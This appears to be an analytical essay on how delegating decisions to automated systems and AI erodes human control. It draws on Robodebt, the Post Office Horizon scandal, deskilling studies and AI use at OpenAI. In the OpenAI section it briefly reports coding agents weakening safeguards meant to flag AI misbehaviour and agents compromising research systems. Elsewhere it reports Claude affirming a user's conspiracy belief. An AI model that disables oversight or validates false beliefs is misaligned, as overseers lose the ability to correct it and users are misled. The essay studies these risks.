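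The comparison is weakest where competition is most intense, as in military uses of AI, because Delft could slow its traffic without risking an attack from a rival. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer guide for AI in weapons and military command. It suggests that most countries may keep a promise nobody can check, but that the country whose compliance matters most may break it.

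## What happens when institutions hand decisions to automated systems

Institutions handed decisions to software long before it could hold a conversation. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of the worst failures in detail, including those of a welfare scheme and a post-office accounting system, as well as a stock-market crash. None involved advanced AI, but they are the closest available evidence of how delegation affects the people who are supposed to stay in charge. Newer evidence comes from hospitals, chatbot conversations and AI companies, and some of it is encouraging.

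### How oversight weakens

People often oversee a system less carefully because it works well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough at other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time.

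Deferring to an automated system can be reasonable in any single case, which makes the habit hard to break. Suppose a system decides yes-or-no benefit claims correctly 99% of the time, and a caseworker does so 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 5.9% of claims (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059), and the system is right in 84% of those disagreements. A caseworker who learns this will stop overruling the system, and her review then adds nothing. She would do better to pass every disagreement to a colleague for a closer look, because the disagreements include 95% of the system's mistakes.

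That only works while she is good at the job. If she seldom decides a claim from scratch, her own accuracy may fall. If it fell to 80%, she would flag 21% of claims, and the system would be right in about 96% of those cases. Her managers would see a slow reviewer whose flags were nearly always wrong, and they might reasonably decide to do without her.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention to each request, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise the agent.

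Experienced staff also leave. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, describes American manufacturers with a growing share of young workers and a group of technical experts close to retirement. Some hoped that AI could use the manuals to help novices troubleshoot machines. This may work well, but if novices stop asking the experts, the company may not find out what the experts knew until a machine fails in a way the manuals don't cover.

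By then the system's records may be the only account of how it reached a decision. A claimant's lawyer can see from a paper file what the caseworker read, but a database may show only the amount owed, and perhaps nobody but the vendor can reconstruct where that figure came from. It also becomes hard to say who is to blame, because it may all be true that the clerk followed the screen, the manager bought an approved product, the vendor built what the contract required, and the minister relied on her officials.

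### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. The scheme used income averaging, which estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing the annual income in their tax records by 26. Benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging gave wrong figures for anyone with irregular work. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second could properly claim benefits then, but averaging made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and lied about it.

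Staff had used averaging before, but they had usually tried to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The department had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, but by late 2016 it was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. Recipients complained as soon as the automated letters went out, and journalists were reporting false debts by the end of 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in early 2017. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, a step that would have risked a binding judgment, and continued the scheme.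 Because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, few other recipients learned of his decision.

The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. By then it had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also calculated that the scheme had cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

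A court therefore stopped the scheme, more than four years after it started. A court that relied on AI might also have stopped it if a claimant had asked whether the law allowed averaging, since the government's lawyers had answered that question correctly in 2014. It might not have helped a claimant who only asked it to check the arithmetic, because the arithmetic was usually correct.

Ministers and senior officials could have switched the software off at any time, and the commission blamed people rather than the software. Automation let officials repeat the same legal error hundreds of thousands of times, with hardly any staff reviewing individual cases who might have objected. It was welfare recipients who lost practical control, over decisions about their own money.

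### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon soon showed shortfalls that subpostmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed contractors, couldn't explain. One of them, Jo Hamilton, followed the helpline's instructions and watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls. It could also bring its own criminal prosecutions, so it investigated and prosecuted cases in which it was the alleged victim.

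About 1,000 people were convicted over roughly 16 years on the basis of Horizon data. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

Subpostmasters could hardly defend themselves, because Fujitsu held the evidence that might have cleared them. Its engineers kept a log of known errors. They could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. After the law changed in 1999, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had reported such problems.

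Some found each other anyway, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003 after disputing Horizon's figures, helped to organise them. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Bates and 554 others eventually sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates drew wide public attention to the scandal.

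Correction took 20 years, counting to the judgment, or about 25, counting to the act of Parliament. Journalists kept the case in public view, but the decisive step came when a civil court made the Post Office and Fujitsu hand over records. AI might have helped a reporter find the same complaint in hundreds of local court stories long before 2009. But an AI weighing the evidence for a court would have made the same mistake as the human judges if it had started from the same presumption and never seen the error log.

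Unlike Robodebt's software, Horizon did not do what its owner wanted. Its owner trusted a faulty system, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when AI works perfectly. But it shows how long an institution can keep believing a machine over the people who use it every day, especially if admitting a fault would mean admitting that it had jailed innocent people.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market's Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, but it regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September.

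At 2:32 pm a large investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

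This made the selling faster. If the market trades 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If the same firms then trade contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the program tries to sell 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared. Every program did roughly what its owner had set it to do. (How much the big order mattered is still in dispute. In 2015 American authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel.)

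At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. But many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

By mid-June regulators had approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands for each share, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19. The rules can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

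Correction took weeks rather than decades partly because everyone with a trading screen had noticed the crash, and many of those who lost money had lawyers and access to regulators. The first safeguard, a pause in trading, was automatic, though people had designed it in advance. It would probably still work if regulators relied on AI, because nobody has to understand a price fall to pause trading for five minutes. But the pause achieves much less if nobody uses it to reconsider. If most trading firms took advice from similar AI systems, they might all resume selling when the market reopened.

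### What people forget when the machine helps

The inquiries explain how institutions failed, but they don't measure whether staff become less skilled. The best-known attempt to measure this effect for AI is a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). At the end of 2021, four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They then randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without AI, so the doctors continued to do some without help.

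The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found one in about 184 of the later examinations, or 39 more. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small.

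The bigger weakness is that the study did not randomize when doctors were exposed to AI. The patients might have differed between the two periods, or something else might have changed at the centres. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Good doctors may have more skill to lose, but the same pattern could appear if some centres' rates had been unusually high by chance in the three months before exposure.

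*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI had made clinicians worse at working without it and found only this study. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring evidence. Doctors may learn from AI in some settings and rely on it in others, and a decline over three months can't show what happens over ten years.

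Patients can still benefit overall if AI finds more extra adenomas than doctors miss because their skills have declined. They are worse off mainly when the AI is unavailable or misses something that an unaided doctor would once have seen. *Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgement.

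### A million and a half conversations

That paper looks for such losses in ordinary use. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect her values. The researchers read only summaries, to protect users' privacy.

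Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In a typical example, Claude told a user that evidence of a conspiracy against her was "CONFIRMED". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages with few changes.

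The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user acting on a false belief or coming back to say she regretted sending a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

An imperfect classifier can also overestimate how often rare events occur. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe could still fall within that margin. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The paper's narrow confidence intervals don't account for such errors.

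In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share of conversations with such risks also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. If companies train AI on what users approve of in the moment, they may make these problems worse even while giving each user what she asked for.

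The study doesn't measure control over institutions, and letting Claude write a love letter doesn't take away a person's vote or job. The study is evidence for one step in the argument about culture, that people sometimes hand over judgements they would rather have made themselves. It is weaker evidence for claims about whole societies.

### From doing the work to watching it

Armstrong and Shah interviewed managers, technical staff and workers at large companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing about their first three years with generative AI. Workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Lawyers reviewed clauses that AI had found, and doctors checked notes that it had written from recordings of their appointments. The companies hadn't made significant layoffs as a result, and the study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

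Some uses of AI required at least as much expertise as before from the people supervising it. At the drug company BMS, staff assemble applications for approval from many specialist documents. Experienced employees can use AI for this because they can tell when a passage is wrong, but novices can't tell and still have to ask human experts. Novices gain experience partly by doing tasks that AI now does, however, and one financial company already worried that people were working together less since they had started using AI.

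Companies also gave up some control over the technology itself. Many first built their own AI tools and later bought them from vendors, so they had less reason to develop deep expertise. Some AI features arrived inside software they already used, and neither the company nor its workers got to decide whether to adopt them.

Other choices kept people in charge. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. A simpler program answered each kind of question with a single approved reply, so managers could read every possible answer in advance.

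The companies were mostly large and long-established, and Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that bigger changes might come from new competitors organised completely differently. Google helped pay for the research. The findings are still useful evidence that delegation does not always follow one path, since companies with similar tools made quite different decisions about what people should do.

### AI companies and their own research

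AI developers have gone much further. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use its coding agents, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if the staff had spent all their time checking that work, they would have had only a little over two and a half hours for each eight hours of it. The ratio could quickly become out of date, as Emberson shows in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

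People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, and attendance fell as the agents got better at this. One team stopped holding the sessions.

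OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that by October agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs for problems, where they succeeded 79% of the time. Monitoring is a form of oversight, so OpenAI is delegating some of the checking as well as the work.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in a survey from the same document, the median researcher said they would rather lose 40% of the team's staff than lose the agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer may overstate what researchers would actually give up. A team that did make this trade would have fewer people to fall back on if it later had to stop using the agents. The article also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI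 said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

OpenAI's managers can still stop important work. In July, after agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and paused some of that training for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might be dangerously good at hacking. The computing power used for the affected kind of training on those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. The company kept control of the models it was worried about, but the total amount of this research hardly changed.

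Academic scientists delegate less. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 who used ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. They did so more often when a task required greater expertise, which suggests that they did not defer most where checking was hardest. Scientists may also check results outside the chat. But those exploring new research directions often asked AI what to investigate, and a bad choice of question is much harder to spot than a bad calculation.

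### Where dependence has helped

Hurricane forecasters increasingly depend on AI, and the public is better off for it. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, made some of that season's most accurate predictions of where Atlantic storms would go. People still write the center's official forecasts. But overruling a model that accurate will often make the forecast worse, so the forecasters, like the caseworker, are tempted to defer.

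Forecasters are much better able to notice if deferring to the AI becomes a mistake. The storm arrives within days, and satellites, aircraft and weather stations record its path independently of the model. The center compares its forecasts with what happened and publishes the errors. It also still has models that calculate the physics of the atmosphere. If the AI got worse, forecasters could know within a season and give it less weight. Subpostmasters had no independent record that the Post Office would accept, so a false shortfall could stand for 20 years.

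The amount of work people delegate is therefore a poor guide to how much control they have lost. The futures exchange's five-second pause took effect without anyone's approval, and it left people with more control over the market. Starbucks Korea required four stages of human approval but had little control over what it published. Delegation is fairly safe when evidence of a mistake can reach someone who can change the system, without passing through the system itself, while the damage can still be repaired. Under Robodebt, the right people received the evidence early and ignored it, so someone outside must also be able to make them act.

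By this standard, OpenAI's use of agents to write code is less worrying than its use of them to watch training runs. Faulty code often fails in an obvious way, while a monitor that misses a problem looks the same as one with nothing to report. Benefit decisions are closer to monitoring, because a wrongly refused claimant may give up and disappear from the records.

Two caseworkers could independently check the automated benefits system by deciding 50 of its 900 daily files without seeing its answers, which would also keep them in practice. With the accuracy assumed earlier, they would disagree with the system on about 59 files in a month of 20 working days. If the system's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, they would disagree on about 77, enough to justify a closer look. The minister would then probably know that something was wrong, but she would still have nobody ready to take over the other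 850 daily files.

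## Whether power serves people it does not depend on

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon eventually won because courts, journalists and voters took their side. The drift argument holds that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. If that is right, this kind of help would dwindle once AI could do people's work. Rulers have always needed their subjects to some degree, but that degree has varied widely, and some groups have done well for decades without much paid work.

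### Taxes, soldiers and revolts

In a classic account, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states came to listen to their subjects because kings fought constantly and needed money and men. Kings could take some of both by force, but they got more by bargaining with the people who had them, and those people wanted something in return, such as a parliament that had to approve taxes. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, then summoned it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war with the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly when they argue that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens.

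Elites may have shared power out of fear as much as for money. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have handed out money instead, but they could have stopped once the danger had passed, whereas the vote let people go on taxing the rich in later years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolution would make the poor 15 a year better off, and that the rich would pay 20 a year to avoid one. If a revolution could succeed in only one year out of five, the rich have a reason to pay only in those years. A promise from the rich to pay is then worth an average of 4 a year rather than 20, which is less than the 15 from a revolution, so the poor do better to revolt when they can. If the poor have the vote, they can collect 20 every year and have no reason to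 revolt.

*Workers of the World, Unite!* tested this theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries as a measure of the threat. It found strong support, and some evidence that war also triggered reform, which fits Tilly's argument. But a neighbour's revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and the test can't fully separate their effects. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that four nearby countries passed democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. It also quotes the opposing view that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Fear also does little to explain why New Zealand let women vote in 1893, after nearly 32,000 of them had signed a petition.

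People who already have the vote are in a stronger position than people demanding it, because rulers would need something like a coup to take it away. But Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that the rich have more reason to attempt a coup when a democracy redistributes more. In the example, a coup saves the rich 20 a year. If AI left the poor without wages and they voted themselves 60 a year, a coup would save the rich 60, and an automated army might make it easier to carry out.

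### What oil revenue does to a state

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. It argues that governments and companies invest in people who bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. A rentier state, which lives largely on income from a resource such as oil, gets little extra revenue from building schools, so it has less incentive to invest in its people. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

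The best evidence on rentier states comes from political science research on whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) scored democracy in 113 states from 0 to 10, using data from 1971 to 1997. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each state's earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

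Ross also looked at how oil might have this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, but controlling for these taxes reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%. By this crude test, taxes explain only a small part of the effect, which fits Zvi's doubts about the tax link. Oil states also spent more on their militaries.

Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil, and comparisons between countries can easily miss such differences. A stricter method, called fixed effects, uses only the changes within each country over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used this method. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach with data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied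 on oil or minerals. As resource wealth rose, democracy tended to decline in only eight of them and to improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those two centuries are irrelevant. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

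Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70% a year for countries without oil and 1.56% for countries with it. Over 22 years at those rates, a country's chance of becoming democratic would be about 56% without oil and 29% with it. Oil states also became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but much less so than other countries.

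Andersen and Ross still find this effect when they use fixed effects, which makes it hard to dismiss, but their estimate of its size depends on when they assume it began. In one of their models, an increase of $2,618 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began after 1984. They also acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

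Researchers still disagree about oil's effect on democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped democracy in some other places. Indonesia and Mexico, which both had plenty of oil and long-standing authoritarian governments, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Ross's original study gives Smith and Waldner some support, because controlling for the Arabian Peninsula reduced oil's estimated effect by about 60%, but didn't eliminate it.

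These studies support a modest version of the drift argument. Since about 1980, some rulers with plenty of oil money seem to have resisted demands for democracy longer than they otherwise could have. The studies are much weaker evidence that an existing democracy would collapse if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes. Andersen and Ross cite research finding no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic.

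A government can also treat people well without giving them a say. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can go back on such concessions, and that with AI surveillance and cheap drones they might no longer have to fear revolts.

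The Gulf states pose another problem for the drift argument. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work. The economy needs them far more than it needs the citizens, yet the citizens get the subsidies and secure government jobs. Slave-owners in the American South also depended completely on the people they enslaved, and treated them brutally. Protection seems to come from being able to withhold something, and a migrant worker whom an employer can replace next month can't withhold much. AI could therefore weaken people's position well before it replaced them all, by making each of them easier to replace.

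### How much Norway proves

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and remained a healthy democracy. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, on why other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a sound legal system and an attentive press. The government invests its oil income in a fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Its guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is roughly $9,000 per Norwegian.

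*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The paper also cites a 2019 study of more countries, which found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. This makes it more plausible that good institutions help if they are in place before the oil is discovered.

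But Norway still depends on Norwegians. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Norway also conscripts both men and women. Its experience shows that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on its people, but not what would happen if the state hardly depended on them at all.

Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil money. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, ruling that the dividend had to compete with other spending for funding each year. Residents can still vote and still get a payment, but politicians decide its size.

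### Pensioners and children

Pensioners are a better test of whether people who do little paid work lose protection. In 1959 about 35% of Americans aged 65 and over were poor by the official measure, compared with 27% of children. By 2023 the rates were about 10% and 15%. Most older Americans still did no paid work, and their poverty rate had fallen largely because Congress had expanded their pensions.

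Children, unlike pensioners, can't vote, so they rely on adults to vote for them. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased payments to families with children, and the child poverty rate fell to 5.2% by a broader measure of poverty that counts such payments. Congress let the increase lapse, other pandemic aid ended too, and a year later the rate was 12.4%. Children had not become less useful to the economy, and they had parents who cared about them, but there weren't enough votes in the Senate to extend the increase.

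Both groups get some of their protection through people the state still needs. A worker may vote for pensions because she would otherwise have to support her parents and expects to grow old herself. If AI replaced nearly everyone, pensioners would keep their own votes but lose these allies' bargaining power.

From 1939 the Nazi government murdered disabled people in institutions, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on the nation. Hitler halted the central gassing programme in August 1941, after it had killed about 70,000 people and a Catholic bishop had protested publicly, but staff went on killing patients by other means. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered. To the extent they did, it was probably because the regime needed the goodwill of the victims' families, who were working and fighting in its war.

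In its strongest version, the drift argument holds that people lose protection as soon as they stop being useful. The history of pensioners is evidence against this. Many voters support pensions, courts enforce them, and hardly anyone questions whether supporting a 90-year-old is worth the money.

### Ruling in the king's name

Kulveit expects rulers to lose power as well, much as British monarchs did while keeping the throne. In a reply to Davidson, he gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these offices collected and could spend the money. The king no longer decides what the tax authority collects, though it still carries his name.

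A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne on tighter terms, and James II lost it to a rival who accepted further limits. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. The commenter argued that British kings gave up the rest of their powers peacefully only after these events, because they knew what might happen if they refused. The equivalent would be AI that seized some countries by force while the others surrendered, which is much closer to the usual story of rebellion.

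The commenter is right about the decisive struggles, but some important steps were peaceful. No British monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's estates in return for a fixed annual payment. William IV dismissed his prime minister in 1834, found that the replacement couldn't command a majority, and reappointed the first about five months later.

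Japan may be a better precedent for quiet drift. From the ninth century, the Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors and governed as regents, often for the children of these marriages. The emperors kept their titles while the family made many of the decisions, mostly without war. But this arrangement could be reversed. In 1068 an emperor whose mother was not a Fujiwara took the throne, and his son held power for about 40 years after officially retiring.

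In Japan, as in Britain, power passed to other people. Kings also needed people who could refuse them. Charles I recalled Parliament because he couldn't pay for his war. If Charles III ordered tax officials to send him the country's tax revenue, they would ignore him. A president whose AI collected taxes and commanded drones exactly as she ordered would have neither problem. Such an AI could turn formal power back into real power, the opposite of what Kulveit predicts.

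Kulveit answers that AI will obey the institution instead of the president. The British case supports this, since tax officials who ignore the king are obeying the law, and nobody calls them rebels. But Parliament had to fight for that obedience, and it can still change the law. If legislators set up a government's AI to refuse a president's unlawful orders, they would hold the power that the president lacked.

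### Most people or everyone

Theories about taxes, revolts and oil explain why rulers might neglect people they don't need. They give no reason to think that the rulers would lose power too, so the claim that everyone would lose control needs separate evidence. Oil money has strengthened the ruling families of the Gulf, who still decide how to spend it. If AI works the way oil does, the likely result is power concentration, with the capital owners Davidson describes among the winners.

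For most people, the most useful evidence would come from democracies that begin to depend on taxes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine would treat state revenues resembling those of oil states as a warning. If several democracies came to have such revenues, and their schools, benefits and fair elections survived a few recessions and changes of government, the drift argument would be much weaker. It would be much stronger if governments began by cutting support for people with no working relatives. Researchers would need to compare similar countries that automated at different speeds to avoid repeating the long argument about whether oil or history explains Saudi Arabia's political system.

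For rulers, the test would be whether an order takes effect after their AI has advised against it. A minister whose order does take effect still has practical control, even if she rarely uses it. Kulveit's prediction would gain support if such orders regularly failed even though no court, legislature or rival official had blocked them. William IV's failure in 1834 wouldn't count, because identifiable people stopped him.

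## Whether people would notice in time to change course

Tom Davidson doubts that obedient AI would ever disempower everyone, and he thinks most work on the danger can wait. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that a slow loss of control would give people years to study the problem as it unfolded, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. He contrasts this with an AI takeover or a coup, which may be too late to stop by the time people see it coming.

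One anonymous participant among the 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought people would badly neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, and that "all the leverage" for avoiding the worst outcomes might lie in those years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The participant was describing a problem that scholars of technology have known about for decades. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) observed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new and nobody knows what it will do. By the time people can see what is wrong with it, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). In his example, a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have warned it about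 the air pollution to come.

Changing course becomes harder over time partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology gains supporters as it spreads. The automated benefits system would soon have the support of its vendor, some consultants and a finance ministry that had already spent the savings.

The first half of the dilemma fits AI less well than it fitted the car, because people have described a gradual loss of control at length before it has happened. In October 2026, CBS News reported researchers' view that the time to prepare was now. But people don't agree that the loss will happen, and they don't know what sign would reveal it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no dramatic moment of loss. Each step could feel like a convenience or a relief.

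Collingridge advised people to make decisions that they could later correct or reverse, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. For the minister in charge of the benefits office, that means keeping enough trained caseworkers to run the office by hand, whether or not she expects the system to fail. This is good advice for someone who can't predict the future, but following it is expensive. If the system works well for 20 years, the office will have paid for caseworkers it hardly ever needed, and a later minister will probably let them go.

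### Dangers that nobody can see

Davidson assumes that somebody will still be studying slow problems when one arises. Sahoo (2026) doubts this in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. ("Post-AGI" means after AI can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting larger dangers that attract less attention. Sahoo thinks AI will make it much worse.

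In his account, AI systems that rank news by the attention it attracts push the most dramatic events to the top, and governments move money and staff to those events. One agency keeps pulling the economist who forecasts slow-moving dangers into emergencies until she quits. The agency then relies on AI for long-range analysis, its remaining staff get less practice at it, and eventually nobody there can tell whether the AI is right.

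Sahoo also gives an equation for this, in which an institution each year keeps a fraction 1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 of its capacity to question AI. *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, and the 0.09 applies only if the capacity goes unused. An institution that delegates everything and never questions the result therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year. It loses half in less than four years and about 94% in 15. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 if the rates are different.

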